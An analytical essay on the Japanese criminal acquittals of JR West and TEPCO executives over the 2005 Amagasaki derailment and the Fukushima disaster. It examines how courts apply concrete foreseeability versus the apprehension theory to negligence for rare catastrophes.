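# The TEPCO and JR West acquittals, and criminal liability for rare catastrophes including those caused by AI

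## The two disasters, the seven defendants and the offence charged

The JR West and TEPCO acquittals are a series of Japanese criminal rulings on two disasters, the derailment of a commuter train at Amagasaki in April 2005 and the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in March 2011. Seven executives stood trial, four from West Japan Railway Company (JR West) and three from Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). No court convicted any of them. The judges' main reason each time was broadly that the prosecution had not proved that the defendants could foresee the danger to the degree that a crime of negligence requires. Any activity whose worst accidents are rare and very large raises the question of how definite a danger must be before it is a crime not to act on it. Japanese courts have considered this question for railways and nuclear plants, and may later have to consider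 it for artificial intelligence.

### The accidents

The train that crashed at Amagasaki was a seven-car rapid service on JR West's Fukuchiyama Line, and its driver was 23 years old, as The Japan Times reported in *JR, train driver faulted in final report on crash* (2007). At Itami station, a few minutes before the crash, he overran the stopping point by about 72 metres. After leaving Itami, he telephoned the conductor and asked him, in effect, to report a shorter overrun. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's official summary of the accident report, *福知山線列車脱線事故に係る鉄道事故調査報告書の概要*, the driver probably believed that the conductor had hung up on him, and was probably listening to the conductor's radio call to the control centre and thinking up excuses when he should have been braking. JR West sent drivers who made mistakes to retraining, which some of them saw as punishment, and the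 investigators thought he feared it. The train entered a right-hand curve at about 116 km/h (about 115 according to the courts), where the limit was 70 km/h. Five cars derailed. The first toppled and hit an apartment building beside the track, and the second hit the same building and folded, leaving almost no space inside. The crash killed 106 passengers and the driver and injured 562 people. The criminal charges covered the 106 passengers and 493 of the injured.

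At 2.46 p.m. on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's north-east coast, about 178 kilometres from the Fukushima plant. The account below follows the Supreme Court of Japan's decision, *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025). The tsunami came over the breakwater and flooded the whole of the main site, which lay 10 metres above the local reference level, and the lower ground where the emergency seawater pumps stood. Reactors 1 to 3 lost the power they needed to cool their fuel, which gives off heat even after a reactor stops. The water in the reactors fell and exposed the fuel, and the metal tubes around it reacted chemically and produced hydrogen. The hydrogen exploded in the reactor 1 building on 12 March and in the reactor 3 building on 14 March. All three reactors melted down, and tens of thousands of people lost their homes (Newsday, 2025). The charge covered only 13 people injured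 by the explosions, three at reactor 1 and ten at reactor 3, and 44 people who died. Of the dead, 43 had been through an evacuation with long journeys and long waits, and the other was a hospital patient whose doctors had to leave. Most of the 44 were elderly patients already in poor health. The prosecution did not attribute any of the deaths to radiation.

### The defendants

Public prosecutors in Kobe charged only one person over the derailment, Masao Yamazaki. They indicted him in July 2009, while he was JR West's president, but the charge concerned a much earlier post. According to the Kobe District Court's published judgment, he joined the national railway as an engineer in 1966, became head of JR West's safety office in 1993 and of its whole railway division in 1996, and left the company in June 1998, almost seven years before the crash. He returned only after it. While he headed the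 division, JR West rebuilt the curve at Amagasaki, cutting its radius from 600 metres to 304. The prosecutors argued that he should then have told his staff to fit the curve with an automatic train stop (ATS), which brakes a train without the driver. They asked for three years' imprisonment.

The same prosecutors declined to charge Masataka Ide, Shojiro Nanya and Takeshi Kakiuchi, JR West's successive presidents from 1992 to 2006. The three were tried because a citizens' panel twice voted for it. The TEPCO case also went to trial through a citizens' panel after prosecutors had dropped it. The defendants in that case were Tsunehisa Katsumata, president from 2002 and chairman from 2008, and the two men who ran the nuclear division under him. Ichiro Takekuro headed the division from 2005, with Sakae Muto as his deputy, and Muto took over in 2010.

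In Japan the prosecution may appeal against an acquittal, so six of the seven defendants had to defend theirs in higher courts. The criminal-law scholar Masahide Maeda traces the JR West proceedings through every court in a commentary on the presidents' case, 前田 (2017), *ＪＲ西日本脱線転覆事故と死傷結果の予見可能性*. His later note on the TEPCO decision, 前田 (2025), *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, reports that the case against one of the three TEPCO defendants was dismissed because he had died the previous October. That defendant was Katsumata, whom two courts had already acquitted.

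| Defendants | First trial | High court | End of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamazaki (JR West) | Kobe District Court, 11 January 2012: acquittal | No appeal | Acquittal final |
| Ide, Nanya and Kakiuchi (JR West) | Kobe District Court, 27 September 2013: acquittal | Osaka High Court, 27 March 2015: appeal fails | Supreme Court, 12 June 2017: appeal fails, acquittals final |
| Takekuro and Muto (TEPCO) | Tokyo District Court, September 2019: acquittal | Tokyo High Court, January 2023: appeal fails | Supreme Court, 5 March 2025: appeal fails, acquittals final |
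| Katsumata (TEPCO) | Tokyo District Court, September 2019: acquittal | Tokyo High Court, January 2023: appeal fails | Death in October 2024, prosecution dismissed |

### The offence

All seven faced the same charge, under Article 211 of the Penal Code. English writers usually call the offence professional negligence causing death or injury. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Details of 2005 (A) 947* (2015), the official translation of a ruling about a health-ministry official and a harmful medicine, calls it "causing death through negligence in the pursuit of social activities". "Social activities" here means, roughly, work and other regular activity that can endanger people. A person commits the offence by failing to take the care that such an activity demands and so causing another person's death or injury. The maximum penalty is five years in prison or a fine of one million yen, according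 to Wikipedia's *Murder in Japanese law*, whereas a person who negligently kills someone outside any such activity faces only a fine of up to 500,000 yen. The Penal Code makes a similar distinction for overturning a train. In the English text on the government's Japanese Law Translation site, doing so negligently carries a fine of up to 300,000 yen, but a person who does so "through professional conduct" can go to prison for up to three years.

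None of this defines how much care is enough, so the courts have had to work that out. When the Kobe District Court acquitted Yamazaki, it asked whether a person of ordinary ability in his type of position, in charge of safety at a large railway company, could have foreseen the deaths and injuries. All the acquittals rest chiefly on this element, foreseeability.

Foresight is no crime by itself, so the prosecution must also show that the defendant broke a duty to avoid the result, and it has to say which act he owed. Maeda is firm on this point: a court cannot convict an executive on the footing that a person in his position had to prevent the harm somehow or other. In the JR West trials the act was an instruction to fit ATS at that one curve. The duty and the foreseeability depend on each other. The Kobe judges said that one cannot ask in the abstract whether an accident was foreseeable;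 one has to ask whether it was foreseeable enough to oblige this person to take this precaution. (This turned out to matter a great deal for TEPCO, where the precaution left in dispute was to shut down the plant.)

Avoidability means that the precaution would have prevented the harm in time. This was easy to show for the Amagasaki crash. ATS uses a transmitter on the track that sends information about upcoming speed limits to a receiver on the train, or checks the train's speed as it passes. The train that crashed already carried working receivers, and the Kobe court found that transmitters a few hundred metres before the curve would have slowed it almost to the limit however badly the driver handled it. Avoidability was harder to show at Fukushima. The lawyers who conducted the prosecution did not prove that TEPCO could have completed sea walls and other works before the tsunami came, so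 a shutdown was the only precaution left to consider.

The defendant's failure must also have caused the deaths. In the train case the link is short, because there was no ATS to brake the train and it derailed. The Fukushima chain is longer. The site flooded, cooling failed, hydrogen exploded, and frail patients did not survive the evacuation. The Supreme Court decided neither case on causation, although the longer chain might seem open to challenge. It described the main issue in the TEPCO case, from the first trial on, as whether the defendants could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the 10-metre site. The later steps in the chain hardly mattered if the defendants could not have foreseen such a tsunami.

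Prosecutors must prove each element beyond reasonable doubt, and separately for each defendant. The presidents' indictment, which the Supreme Court of Japan summarised in *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2017), illustrates how exact this proof must be. It alleged that Ide should have ordered ATS when the company rebuilt the curve and brought in a new timetable; that Nanya should have ordered it promptly after he took over in April 1997; and that Kakiuchi should have ordered it at a management meeting on 29 September 2003, or at the latest with a timetable change from that December. All three were charged over the same crash, but the court had to consider what each man knew, or could have known, when he had the chance to act. High office does not make up for missing evidence, and the Kobe court said in Yamazaki's case that a person's rank does not settle what the criminal law required him to do.

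The standard of proof matters more here than in most trials. A judge can acquit on a reasonable doubt about whether the disaster was foreseeable, and such doubt is not hard to find when experts disagreed about the danger beforehand.

### Why neither company was a defendant

JR West ran the trains and TEPCO ran the plant, but prosecutors could charge only individuals. Japanese law allows a company to be punished only under a dual liability provision, a clause in a particular statute by which the company pays a fine when someone working for it commits an offence against that statute. The legal scholar Naoya Iwao puts the number of laws and regulations with such clauses at close to 700 in *Corporate Crime in Japan* (2022), among them the competition and securities laws. The Penal Code has none, so a company cannot commit professional negligence causing death or injury, which is a Penal Code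 offence. The general rule still applies, according to Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers.

This leaves a gap between what a company ought to have known and what any one person in it did know, which the Kobe District Court acknowledged. The judges found that JR West had not properly analysed the risk of trains overturning on curves, and that its safety measures fell short of what people could expect of a leading railway. They also accepted that Yamazaki could be criticised for lacking foresight. The prosecutors argued that a railway must imagine every situation that could arise and guard against it, and that Yamazaki had this duty because he was the one person who received all the information. The court refused to transfer the company's obligations to him. It said that negligence is an individual's failure to take the care that criminal law demands of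 that individual, and that an organisation's duty does not lower the degree of foreseeability the prosecution must prove against him.

Maeda calls this separation of personal guilt from corporate responsibility the prevailing view in Japan, and he thinks the JR West acquittals were right by the existing standards. But he sees considerable force in the objection that the executives who did least to study a danger or collect information about it may be the most likely to escape. If a railway company never works out which curves can overturn a train, for example, its executives won't know that a particular curve can. He suggests that for something as hazardous as a nuclear plant, a decision not to simulate accidents, or not to set up a department to gather warnings, could itself be the negligent act. The charge against the TEPCO executives was different, because TEPCO had commissioned a study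 of tsunami heights at the plant and the dispute was over how seriously its executives had to take the result.

Both prosecutions also faced a simpler difficulty, which the legal terms tend to hide. Criminal negligence is supposed to punish people for ignoring what they could have seen coming, so it is hard to see how anyone can be guilty of failing to prevent something very unlikely. Trains ran round the rebuilt curve at Amagasaki for eight years before one overturned. The oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi had been in service for about forty years when the tsunami came. On nearly any day in those years, an executive who predicted that nothing would happen that day would have been right, and money spent on the precaution would have looked wasted.

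## What must be foreseeable: a definite danger or a general fear

A rare accident can still be foreseeable, because a Japanese court asks what a person in the defendant's position could have foreseen, not what he should have expected to happen. It is harder to decide how much of the accident he had to be able to foresee. Anyone who runs a railway or a chemical plant knows that something may go wrong one day, so the law has to require something more specific than that, but short of the date and the names of the dead, which nobody could foresee.

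Japanese courts require concrete foreseeability. The usual formula comes from a Sapporo High Court ruling of 18 March 1976, which the criminal-law scholar Katsunori Kai quotes in *爆発死傷事故と過失責任*, a study of negligence in fatal explosions. The defendant must have been able to foresee the particular result that the offence names, such as a person's death or injury, and the basic part of the causal chain leading to it. Judges test this by asking whether an ordinary person in the defendant's position and actual circumstances could have foreseen both.

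"Concrete" describes what that person could have pictured, not how probable it was. An engineer may know exactly how a worn valve would burst and rightly expect it to hold for another fifty years, which makes the danger concrete but improbable. The owner of a large factory can be almost certain that somebody will eventually get hurt there and still be unable to identify a specific hazard. Judges do consider probability when deciding how much a defendant had to do about a danger, but the Sapporo formula sets no minimum probability.

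The defendant need not have thought of the danger himself either. At New Year 1956, 124 people died in a crowd crush at Yahiko shrine, a case that Maeda (2016) discusses in *社会の変化と過失犯論の展開*. The trial court acquitted the shrine's staff because a crush the year before had happened during the festivities, while the fatal one happened afterwards. In 1967 the Supreme Court upheld a finding of negligence. It accepted that such disasters had been rare and were little known, but reasoned that attendance was rising every year and the earlier crush was a warning, so common sense was enough to foresee a disaster if nobody controlled the crowd.

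### How much detail the courts require

Maeda points out that no court asks whether the defendant could have foreseen that a particular victim would die at a particular minute. He gives the example of someone who leaves a small, powerful bomb on a train and cannot even remember where he put it. That person is guilty of negligently causing death even though he could not have said who would be sitting nearby.

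When it is hard to judge directly whether the final harm was foreseeable, the courts look for an intermediate event that would lead an ordinary person who foresaw it to foresee the death or injury too. For the Amagasaki crash, that event was a derailment. In Maeda's reading, "the basic part of the causal chain" is the courts' name for this intermediate event. On that reading, showing that the defendant could foresee the event is a way to prove that he could foresee the harm, not an additional requirement for the prosecution.

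Much then depends on how broadly the judges describe the step, and this decided the Kintetsu Ikoma tunnel fire case. A qualified worker joining power cables in the railway tunnel left out one of two kinds of copper earthing plate. The plates were meant to lead induced current (current that the live cable sets up in the metal around it) safely into the ground. Once the cables carried 22,000 volts, the induced current could not reach the ground. It flowed for a long time through a layer of the connector that was not meant to carry it, and formed a carbonised path that conducted electricity. The connector and then the cables caught fire. A train stopped in the smoke, and one person died and 43 were injured.

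The Osaka District Court acquitted the worker in 1995 because it considered the carbonised path an essential part of the causal chain, and he could not have foreseen it. The Osaka High Court disagreed in 1998. It treated the path as a detail and the long flow of current through the wrong part as essential. On 20 December 2000 the Supreme Court sided with the High Court. In a decision barely a page long, it assumed that the worker could not have specifically foreseen the carbonised path. It held that he could still have foreseen that current flowing for a long time where it did not belong might start a fire, and that this was enough for foreseeability.

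Kai thinks the first court was right. Without the carbonised path, there was no obvious reason for that spot to burn, and he shares another scholar's worry that this reasoning could make a fire foreseeable almost anywhere. But he also reports a limit that Kazutoshi Sugimoto draws from the cases: the accident must belong to the kind of danger that the omitted precaution was meant to prevent. An earthing plate is meant to prevent stray current, and stray current caused the fire. The conviction looks sound on that test, and a worker did not need to understand carbonisation to see why he should fit the plate.

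Courts have not always described accidents so broadly. In 1983 the Tokyo District Court acquitted men who had worked on an underground railway at Itabashi, where workers had reburied a gas pipe that later broke, causing a gas explosion. Uneven pressure in the soil had pushed the pipe's supports sideways. The judges treated that movement as the essential step and found that even specialists could not have predicted it. They could easily have reached a different answer if they had asked only whether a buried pipe might break.

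In 2009 the Supreme Court was more generous to the prosecution. A cavity under a beach at Akashi had collapsed beneath a four-year-old child, who later died. The court held that officials could have foreseen the sand washing out and the ground giving way somewhere along the jetty, though not at that exact spot. (Kai objects that engineers did not understand the mechanism at the time.)

This matters especially for rare catastrophes, since most of them happen only when several things fail together. Justice Naoto Otani addressed the point in a 2016 separate opinion on a gas explosion at a hot-spring facility in Tokyo. He wrote that a long chain of failures can look freakish as a whole, yet each link may be foreseeable if the intermediate events are described somewhat abstractly. He did not think the hot-spring case needed this method, because the defendant had designed the gas-removal system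 and had failed to pass on how to maintain it.

### Arsenic in milk powder

The apprehension theory sets a much lower standard. It is enough that an ordinary person would have feared some kind of harm and that a reasonable precaution was available, even if the defendant could not have foreseen any particular chain of events. The theory grew out of a mass poisoning of babies in western Japan in 1955. Shi (2025) reconstructs the case court by court in *危惧感説の再検討*.

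Morinaga's factory at Tokushima added disodium phosphate to its milk powder to make it dissolve better. It bought an industrial grade from a local dealer, who had delivered the genuine chemical nine times. Between April and July 1955 the dealer instead supplied, under the same name, a product that was made from alumina manufacturing waste and contained a harmful amount of arsenic. The factory used it without testing it. According to Shi, 49 infants died and 725 fell ill.

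Prosecutors charged the factory manager and the head of production. The Tokushima District Court acquitted both in 1963 because it found that they were entitled to trust a reliable supplier. In 1966 the Takamatsu High Court quashed the acquittals and sent the case back. It rejected the claim that industrial disodium phosphate was itself dangerous, since the real chemical never contained enough arsenic to hurt anyone. But it held that the defendants could foresee that a delivery might not be what the label said. The judges reasoned that people hesitate to eat something that wasn't made as food until they know where it came from, and they equated this unease with foresight of the danger. They also stressed that the factory could have ordered a grade with a guaranteed composition or run a simple chemical test without much money, labour or equipment.

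The Supreme Court dismissed the defendants' appeal in 1969, but it did not endorse a test of mere unease. According to Maeda, it read the High Court as having found that the defendants could foresee a chemical rich in arsenic getting in. The Tokushima District Court went further on retrial. On 28 November 1973 it convicted only the head of production and sentenced him to three years' imprisonment. It held that a person need not be able to foresee the specific course of events. A fear that some kind of danger could not be ruled out, even an unspecified one, was enough to require reasonable precautions.

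The 1973 judges took most of this from Hideo Fujiki, the criminal-law scholar who had built the theory on the High Court's ruling. Fujiki had held the opposite view in 1957, when he wrote that a person who stores gunpowder is not negligent merely because gunpowder explodes. For that, he must also be able to foresee what might set it off. By 1969 Fujiki was thinking about new technology. He noted that builders add a margin of strength beyond what their calculations require because they know some factors are unknown to them. If a cheap margin of this kind would have prevented an accident, he did not think it unfair to punish the person who left it out, even if nobody could have described the accident beforehand. He applied the same reasoning to new medicines and to feeding people an unfamiliar species of fish. In Shi's reading, the theory's central claim is that fairness requires those who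 knowingly create unknown risks to answer for them, rather than leave the victims to bear the loss.

Fujiki did not regard the Morinaga poisoning as a true case of unknown danger, and he had a point, because arsenic was a familiar poison and chemical testing a familiar precaution. The case shows that a vague fear can justify a simple check, but the theory would need much stronger support to justify closing down a large technology.

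The Sapporo High Court rejected the theory in 1976, a little over two years after the Tokushima conviction. In the case before it, someone at Hokkaido University had connected the cables of an electric scalpel the wrong way round, creating an abnormal circuit that burned the patient. The judges said that if an unspecific fear were enough, negligence would have no limit and people would be held responsible for more than their own fault. According to Maeda, the court still upheld a finding of negligence under its stricter test. Later courts have generally followed the ruling.

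### Four things weighed together

Maeda thinks the two theories differ only in degree, because a general fear is a very weak form of foreseeability. In the JR West trials, for example, everyone could accept that a driver might some day take a curve much too fast, but the Supreme Court held that this was not enough to support the duty in the charge.

Maeda argues that courts weigh four things together to decide how much foreseeability is enough: how valuable the activity is, how grave the harm expected from it would be, how far the defendant could foresee that harm, and how demanding a precaution society expects. If the activity is valuable and the precaution would badly disrupt it, the prosecution has to prove a higher degree of foreseeability. If the harm would be grave and the public expects great care, a lower degree may be enough. In the milk case, a slight suspicion was enough because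 the customers were babies and the test was cheap. A vague worry would hardly be enough to require shutting down a power station, because the shutdown would be so disruptive.

Maeda also attributes the law's changes to changes in public feeling. He connects the leniency of the early post-war decades with the value people placed on economic growth and motor traffic, and the harsher theories of the years after 1965 with pollution. He thinks public feeling changed first and legal theory followed. This is persuasive as history, but the account works less well as a rule of criminal law, because the four factors have no common unit and a manager cannot know in advance how a court will weigh them after a disaster. Gravity in particular will seem to weigh more after people have died.

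### Where one accident is too many

The best argument for the apprehension theory concerns activities so dangerous that society cannot wait for an accident to learn their risks. Yasunori Funayama, a pupil of Fujiki's, made this argument about Fukushima in a book with the lawyer Motoharu Furukawa, to which Maeda responds at length. If the law punishes people only for dangers that have already struck and that they can predict with confidence, no one can be punished for the first nuclear disaster. Funayama requires more than a feeling of unease. He would hold people responsible for a danger that has never occurred and whose mechanism is uncertain, so long as one could rationally predict that it might occur and the nature of the business justified the burden.

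The Tokushima court similarly held in 1973 that the duty grows heavier where the harm could be exceptionally serious, and included large explosions and train accidents among its examples. Shi observes that the courts in the JR West and TEPCO cases did not follow this approach, and limited the duty to what the degree of foreseeability would support. Maeda quotes Takuto Yasuda as writing that criminal law should recognise no permitted risk in running a nuclear plant, but adds that Yasuda does not rule out weighing altogether.

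Maeda replies that Funayama has made concrete foreseeability narrower than it is. In 1968, an industrial fluid containing PCBs leaked into rice-bran oil and poisoned people across western Japan. The toxicity of PCBs became widely known only afterwards, but the courts still found the accident foreseeable. So defendants do not automatically escape liability because a disaster is the first of its kind. Maeda concedes, though, that the apprehension theory explains some convictions more easily.

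The theory is hard to defend against the complaint that it punishes people for harm they had no means of identifying. In an older essay that Shi summarises, Maeda objected that almost everything people do in a modern society causes some apprehension. Shi also reports a more precise objection from Takaaki Matsumiya. Suppose a man ought to have made inquiries, but the inquiries would not have revealed the danger. Under the theory, a court might still convict him because the extra care could by luck have prevented the accident, which would mean punishing him for not being lucky.

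Under Matsumiya's approach, a situation that ought to cause a general fear obliges a person to find out more, but he is negligent only if proper inquiry would have shown him a danger definite enough to make him act. This seems the better use of Fujiki's idea, because it covers an executive who deliberately avoided inquiring. It is less useful against an executive who did inquire and received an answer that the experts disputed.

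## The JR West trials: whether the danger of one curve could be known

Nobody at JR West had asked how fast a train could take the curve at Amagasaki, so the company never had a disputed expert opinion to weigh. The courts had to decide whether a senior executive who knew the ordinary facts about the line could have realized for himself that trains might overturn there. Those facts look damning together, and the judges spent much of their effort on whether anyone had a reason to connect them before 2005.

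### The curve and the missing equipment

JR West tightened the curve as part of a project to run Fukuchiyama Line trains through onto the Tozai Line, an underground line it was about to open. It first planned for the trains to cross the Tokaido Line's tracks on the level. It later chose a bridge, and the new route to the bridge had a sharper bend. The bend came into use on 21 December 1996. With the radius down from 600 metres to 304, the speed limit fell from 95 km/h to 70.

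The outward force on a train in a curve grows with the square of its speed, and halving the radius roughly doubles it. Engineers raise the outer rail to cancel part of this force. If the train goes fast enough, the remaining force takes all the weight off the inner wheels and the train starts to roll over. The Kobe District Court found that the front car of the crashed train would have started to roll over at between 105 and 110 km/h, most likely at about 108. The line before the curve was flat and nearly straight for more than four kilometres, and the speed limit there was 120 km/h. A driver who kept to that limit but failed to brake for the curve could therefore overturn the train. The train in 2005 entered the curve at about 115 km/h.

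JR West used two improved types of ATS, and either would have prevented the derailment. With ATS-P, onboard equipment calculates the maximum speed allowed at each point before the curve, applies the brakes if the train exceeds it, and releases them once the train has slowed enough. ATS-SW, a cruder system, measures speed by the time a train takes to pass between two transmitters, and if the train is too fast, the emergency brake stops it. The court put the cost of fitting the curve at around 800,000 yen for ATS-P and 800,000 to 1.2 million yen for ATS-SW.

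In September 2003, JR West's management approved ATS-P for this part of the Fukuchiyama Line, including the curve, but installation was unfinished on the day of the crash. The system came into use in June 2005, about two months later.

### Yamazaki and the freight train in Hokkaido

Prosecutors at first alleged that Yamazaki actually knew, by about December 1996, that a speeding train could overturn at this curve. They pointed out that JR West was fitting ATS-P to curves with a radius under 450 metres on its busiest lines, and this curve was now much tighter than that. The March 1997 timetable also raised the number of inbound rapid trains from 34 a day to 94. Prosecutors suggested that Yamazaki's motive was fear that an exception for one curve would break the policy of fitting ATS line by line and lead to demands for spending elsewhere.

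Their most specific evidence concerned a derailment on the Hakodate Line in Hokkaido. On 4 December 1996 a freight train's driver grew drowsy on a long descent. The train reached a curve with a 300-metre radius at about 118 km/h, where the limit was 60 km/h, and twenty wagons derailed. On 25 December, four days after the new curve at Amagasaki opened, Yamazaki attended a meeting of the railway division. A paper for the meeting, about fitting ATS-P to the Kyoto and Kobe lines, listed the Hakodate derailment as an accident that ATS-P would have prevented.

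This understandably impressed the prosecutors, since the two curves had almost the same radius and the paper named the remedy. But the judges thought the accidents were very different. The freight train had run away downhill and was far above the limit before it reached the curve. At Amagasaki the track was level, and the danger came from a driver who more or less kept to the limit on the straight and then did not brake. The paper mentioned the derailment only to argue that ATS-P was better than ATS-SW, and gave no guidance on where to install either.

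The judges also considered what other railways had learned from the derailment. JR Freight, which ran the train, installed equipment to stop its locomotives from running away on those slopes. JR Hokkaido, which owned the track, did not fit ATS to check speeds on curves, even at the spot where the wagons had come off. The court found no railway in Japan that did so because of the accident. Other earlier accidents were not much closer to what happened at Amagasaki. Speeding trains had derailed on curves of the national railway and its successors six times since 1961, including the Hakodate derailment. Five of the six derailments happened downhill on quiet lines and involved locomotives or freight wagons. The court's descriptions mention injuries in four of them and no deaths.

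The timetable evidence was also weaker than it first appeared. JR West ran more trains from March 1997, but it gave them more time. The fastest rapid service now had 17 minutes 10 seconds to get from Takarazuka to Amagasaki, compared with 15 minutes 20 seconds a year earlier. Drivers needed to reach only about 100 km/h before the curve, which was too slow to overturn a train even if they never braked. Yamazaki left in June 1998. By 2005 JR West had tightened the schedule, and the fastest train made an extra stop, had 16 minutes 25 seconds with no slack, and often approached the curve at close to 120 km/h.

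In their closing argument, the prosecutors changed their position and said that Yamazaki did not need to have known about this curve. It was enough that a driver might some day, for some reason, enter it too fast, however improbable that was. The judges accepted that the accident was foreseeable in this sense. But they thought this foresight hardly differed from the vague fear that is enough under the apprehension theory, and was too weak to oblige him to single out this curve for ATS.

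This is why the low cost of the equipment did not lead to a conviction. It was easy to fit once someone had decided that this curve needed it, but nobody had given Yamazaki a reason to decide that. The prosecutors argued that no one at JR West had considered ATS there, meaning to show that only he was in a position to act, but this also showed that he had received no warning.

### The presidents and the five findings

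Ide, Nanya and Kakiuchi were further removed from the curve than Yamazaki, whose post reported to the president. Their indictment alleged that they had a duty to tell the head of the railway division to fit ATS there. The appointed attorneys, whom the court chose to prosecute the three, sought three years' imprisonment for each, The Japan Times reported. The Kobe District Court acquitted them but said that installing ATS would have been technically and financially easy, according to an editorial in The Japan Times. The Osaka High Court dismissed the appeal, and presiding judge Nobuyuki Yokota said that the three could not have foreseen the danger, The Japan Times reported.

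The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2017 on the strength of five findings about the period before the crash:

- No law required railways to fit ATS to curves, or to use a type of ATS that checked speed.
- Most railways had not fitted it to curves. Three companies in the JR group had, JR West among them, and so had 13 of 113 private railways.
- No railway in Japan decided where to fit it by calculating which curves could overturn a train.
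- At JR West the decision belonged to the head of the railway division, and the presidents had little chance to see information about individual curves.
- JR West had more than 2,000 curves with a radius of 300 metres or less, and nobody in the company had regarded this one as more dangerous than the rest.

The court concluded that the presidents could not have recognised that this particular curve "posed a high degree of danger", as The Japan Times (2017) worded it in English.

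The appointed attorneys had argued that it was enough for the presidents to know that a train will derail if its driver goes far over the limit. The Supreme Court replied that this knowledge could not give rise to the duty alleged in the charge, because no law required ATS on curves and most railways did without it.

Justice Onuki reasoned in a concurring opinion that drivers sometimes fail to brake and a train may overturn as a result, but that this is true of curves in general. If knowing of this general risk obliged a president to order ATS for one curve, he would have had to order it for a great many at once. Onuki thought it excessive to require this of a company's president on pain of criminal punishment, given the law and practice of the time. Like the Kobe judges, he assessed foreseeability in relation to the duty alleged in the charge. He also rejected a comparison with the hotel-fire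 cases, in which the defendants knew that they lacked fire protection the law already required.

I think the prosecution's main difficulty was that its evidence of foreseeability did not match the precaution it proposed. The general knowledge that trains can overturn on curves was easy to prove, but it supported only a general duty, such as a programme to find and protect dangerous curves. ATS at a single curve was cheap, but to establish a duty to install it there, the prosecution needed evidence of danger at that particular curve. The attorneys argued that the general knowledge was enough to require ATS at the one curve, and the courts rejected that argument.

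### Whether the number of curves is an excuse

The figure of 2,000 is less significant than it looks, because it counts curves by radius, and a tight curve is harmless if trains always approach it slowly. The curve at Amagasaki was dangerous because trains could approach it at 120 km/h. The Kobe judges counted 191 curves at least as tight in the Osaka branch, which ran this part of the line, but only 80 of those were on main lines between stations.

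A simple comparison of speed limits would have narrowed the search much further, leaving four of several thousand curves. At Amagasaki the limit dropped by 50 km/h at the start of the curve. According to the Kobe judgment, only three other JR West curves without ATS had a drop that large, and after the crash two of them were found to carry a risk of trains overturning.

The prosecutors argued that the difference between the speed limits should have alerted Yamazaki. The court answered that the difference would have meant little to him unless he also thought to compare the approach speed with the speed at which a train overturns, which no railway was doing. Drivers who had worked the line in his time knew both limits, and none testified that they had feared a train would overturn there.

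The court also looked at JR Central, another company in the JR group, which in 1998 began fitting ATS to curves where trains had to slow down by 40 km/h or more. Trains were not at risk of overturning on any of the five curves it chose this way. The judges took this as a sign that the size of the required slowdown did not show whether a curve was dangerous.

I'm not convinced by that last step, because when the equipment is this cheap, a rule that picks out some harmless curves is still useful if it also picks out the deadly ones. JR West's own running plans had trains slowing from more than 115 km/h to 70 at Amagasaki, so the curve would have met JR Central's rule. The timing does help Yamazaki, who left in the year the rule came into use and did not know about it. It helps Kakiuchi less, because his alleged failure dates from autumn 2003, shortly before the timetable became tight. But by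 then JR West had approved ATS for the whole stretch of line, and the only complaint left against Kakiuchi was that he did not have this curve equipped first. The Supreme Court did not discuss JR Central's rule in its decision.

The number of curves might also seem to make matters worse, since a railway with many dangerous curves exposes its passengers to more danger than a railway with one. After the crash JR West fitted ATS to 1,292 curves, and at least 89 of them carried a risk of overturning by the standard the government had by then adopted. At the Kobe court's prices, those 89 would have cost roughly 70 to 110 million yen. Even 2,000 curves would have cost 1.6 to 2.4 billion, no more than a third of the 7.2 billion that JR West approved in 1997 for ATS-P on one long stretch of main line. (The price could well have been higher on lines where the trains lacked the right receivers.)

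So JR West could probably have afforded a general programme, and the number of curves is a poor excuse for the company. It is a better one for an individual executive, since a dangerous curve is harder to notice among many. The courts never had to decide whether JR West should have had such a programme, because only individuals were on trial and the charge was about one curve.

### Whether the rulings reward ignorance

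If an engineer had worked out the overturning speed and sent Yamazaki a memo, the prosecutors could have shown that he had been warned. JR West's executives were safer in court because nobody had done the calculation. This is uncomfortable, especially because an engineer named Kunieda had published a formula for it in 1972. The formula estimates how much weight the outward force, the swaying of the cars and the wind take off a train's inner wheels.

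The old national railway had also come close to the right answer. In a May 1978 paper, one of its committees concluded that trains running at 95 km/h or more needed speed checks on curves tighter than 450 metres. A 1982 paper limited this to curves where such checks seemed "particularly necessary", but the Kobe judges could not find anything in it that identified those curves. JR West took over the 450-metre figure but applied it only on lines it had already chosen for ATS-P, so which curves got ATS had little to do with the danger. When Yamazaki left, JR West had fitted ATS to 65 curves. By the test the government first used after the crash, a train could not have overturned on any of them at its normal approach speed.

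The courts' reliance on common practice makes the objection stronger. If no railway calculates which curves can overturn a train, each can defend itself by citing the others' practice, and the first to do the calculation takes on a legal risk that the rest avoid. In a paper written nearly sixteen years after the crash, JR West called the crash an organisational accident and asked why the company had not fitted ATS at that curve sooner. Some of the bereaved wanted the company to have to answer that question under criminal law, and The Japan Times (2017) reported calls for such a reform after the Supreme Court's decision.

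The rulings can reasonably be defended on the ground that a person who never thinks of a danger is less blameworthy than one who suspects it and deliberately avoids finding out. Justice Onuki seems to have had this distinction in mind. He noted that JR West was already fitting ATS to the line, and he saw no sign that the presidents had any reason to avoid learning how dangerous the curve was. A court that followed him might treat deliberate avoidance differently, although he did not say it would be enough for a conviction.

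Maeda goes further and suggests that a nuclear operator's failure to study accidents or collect warnings could itself be negligent. He adds that this probably holds for railways too, if perhaps to a lesser degree. He connects this with an older theory, which Fujiki also held, that a court should first judge the company's activity as a whole. If the company fell short, the court would then divide the responsibility among individuals by rank, with the president near the top. Under this approach, a president could no longer defend himself by saying that the information had stayed with his subordinates or that nobody had collected it.

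But Maeda says that, under current Japanese law, a court must still find enough foreseeability to support a duty, judged by the ordinary standards of transport operators and in light of past accidents. That condition limits much of his suggestion's effect, because railways did not ordinarily calculate the risk, and most of the past accidents involved locomotives or freight wagons running downhill. His suggestion would matter most where other companies study a danger and one does not, or where the possible harm is so large that a court refuses to be guided by industry practice.

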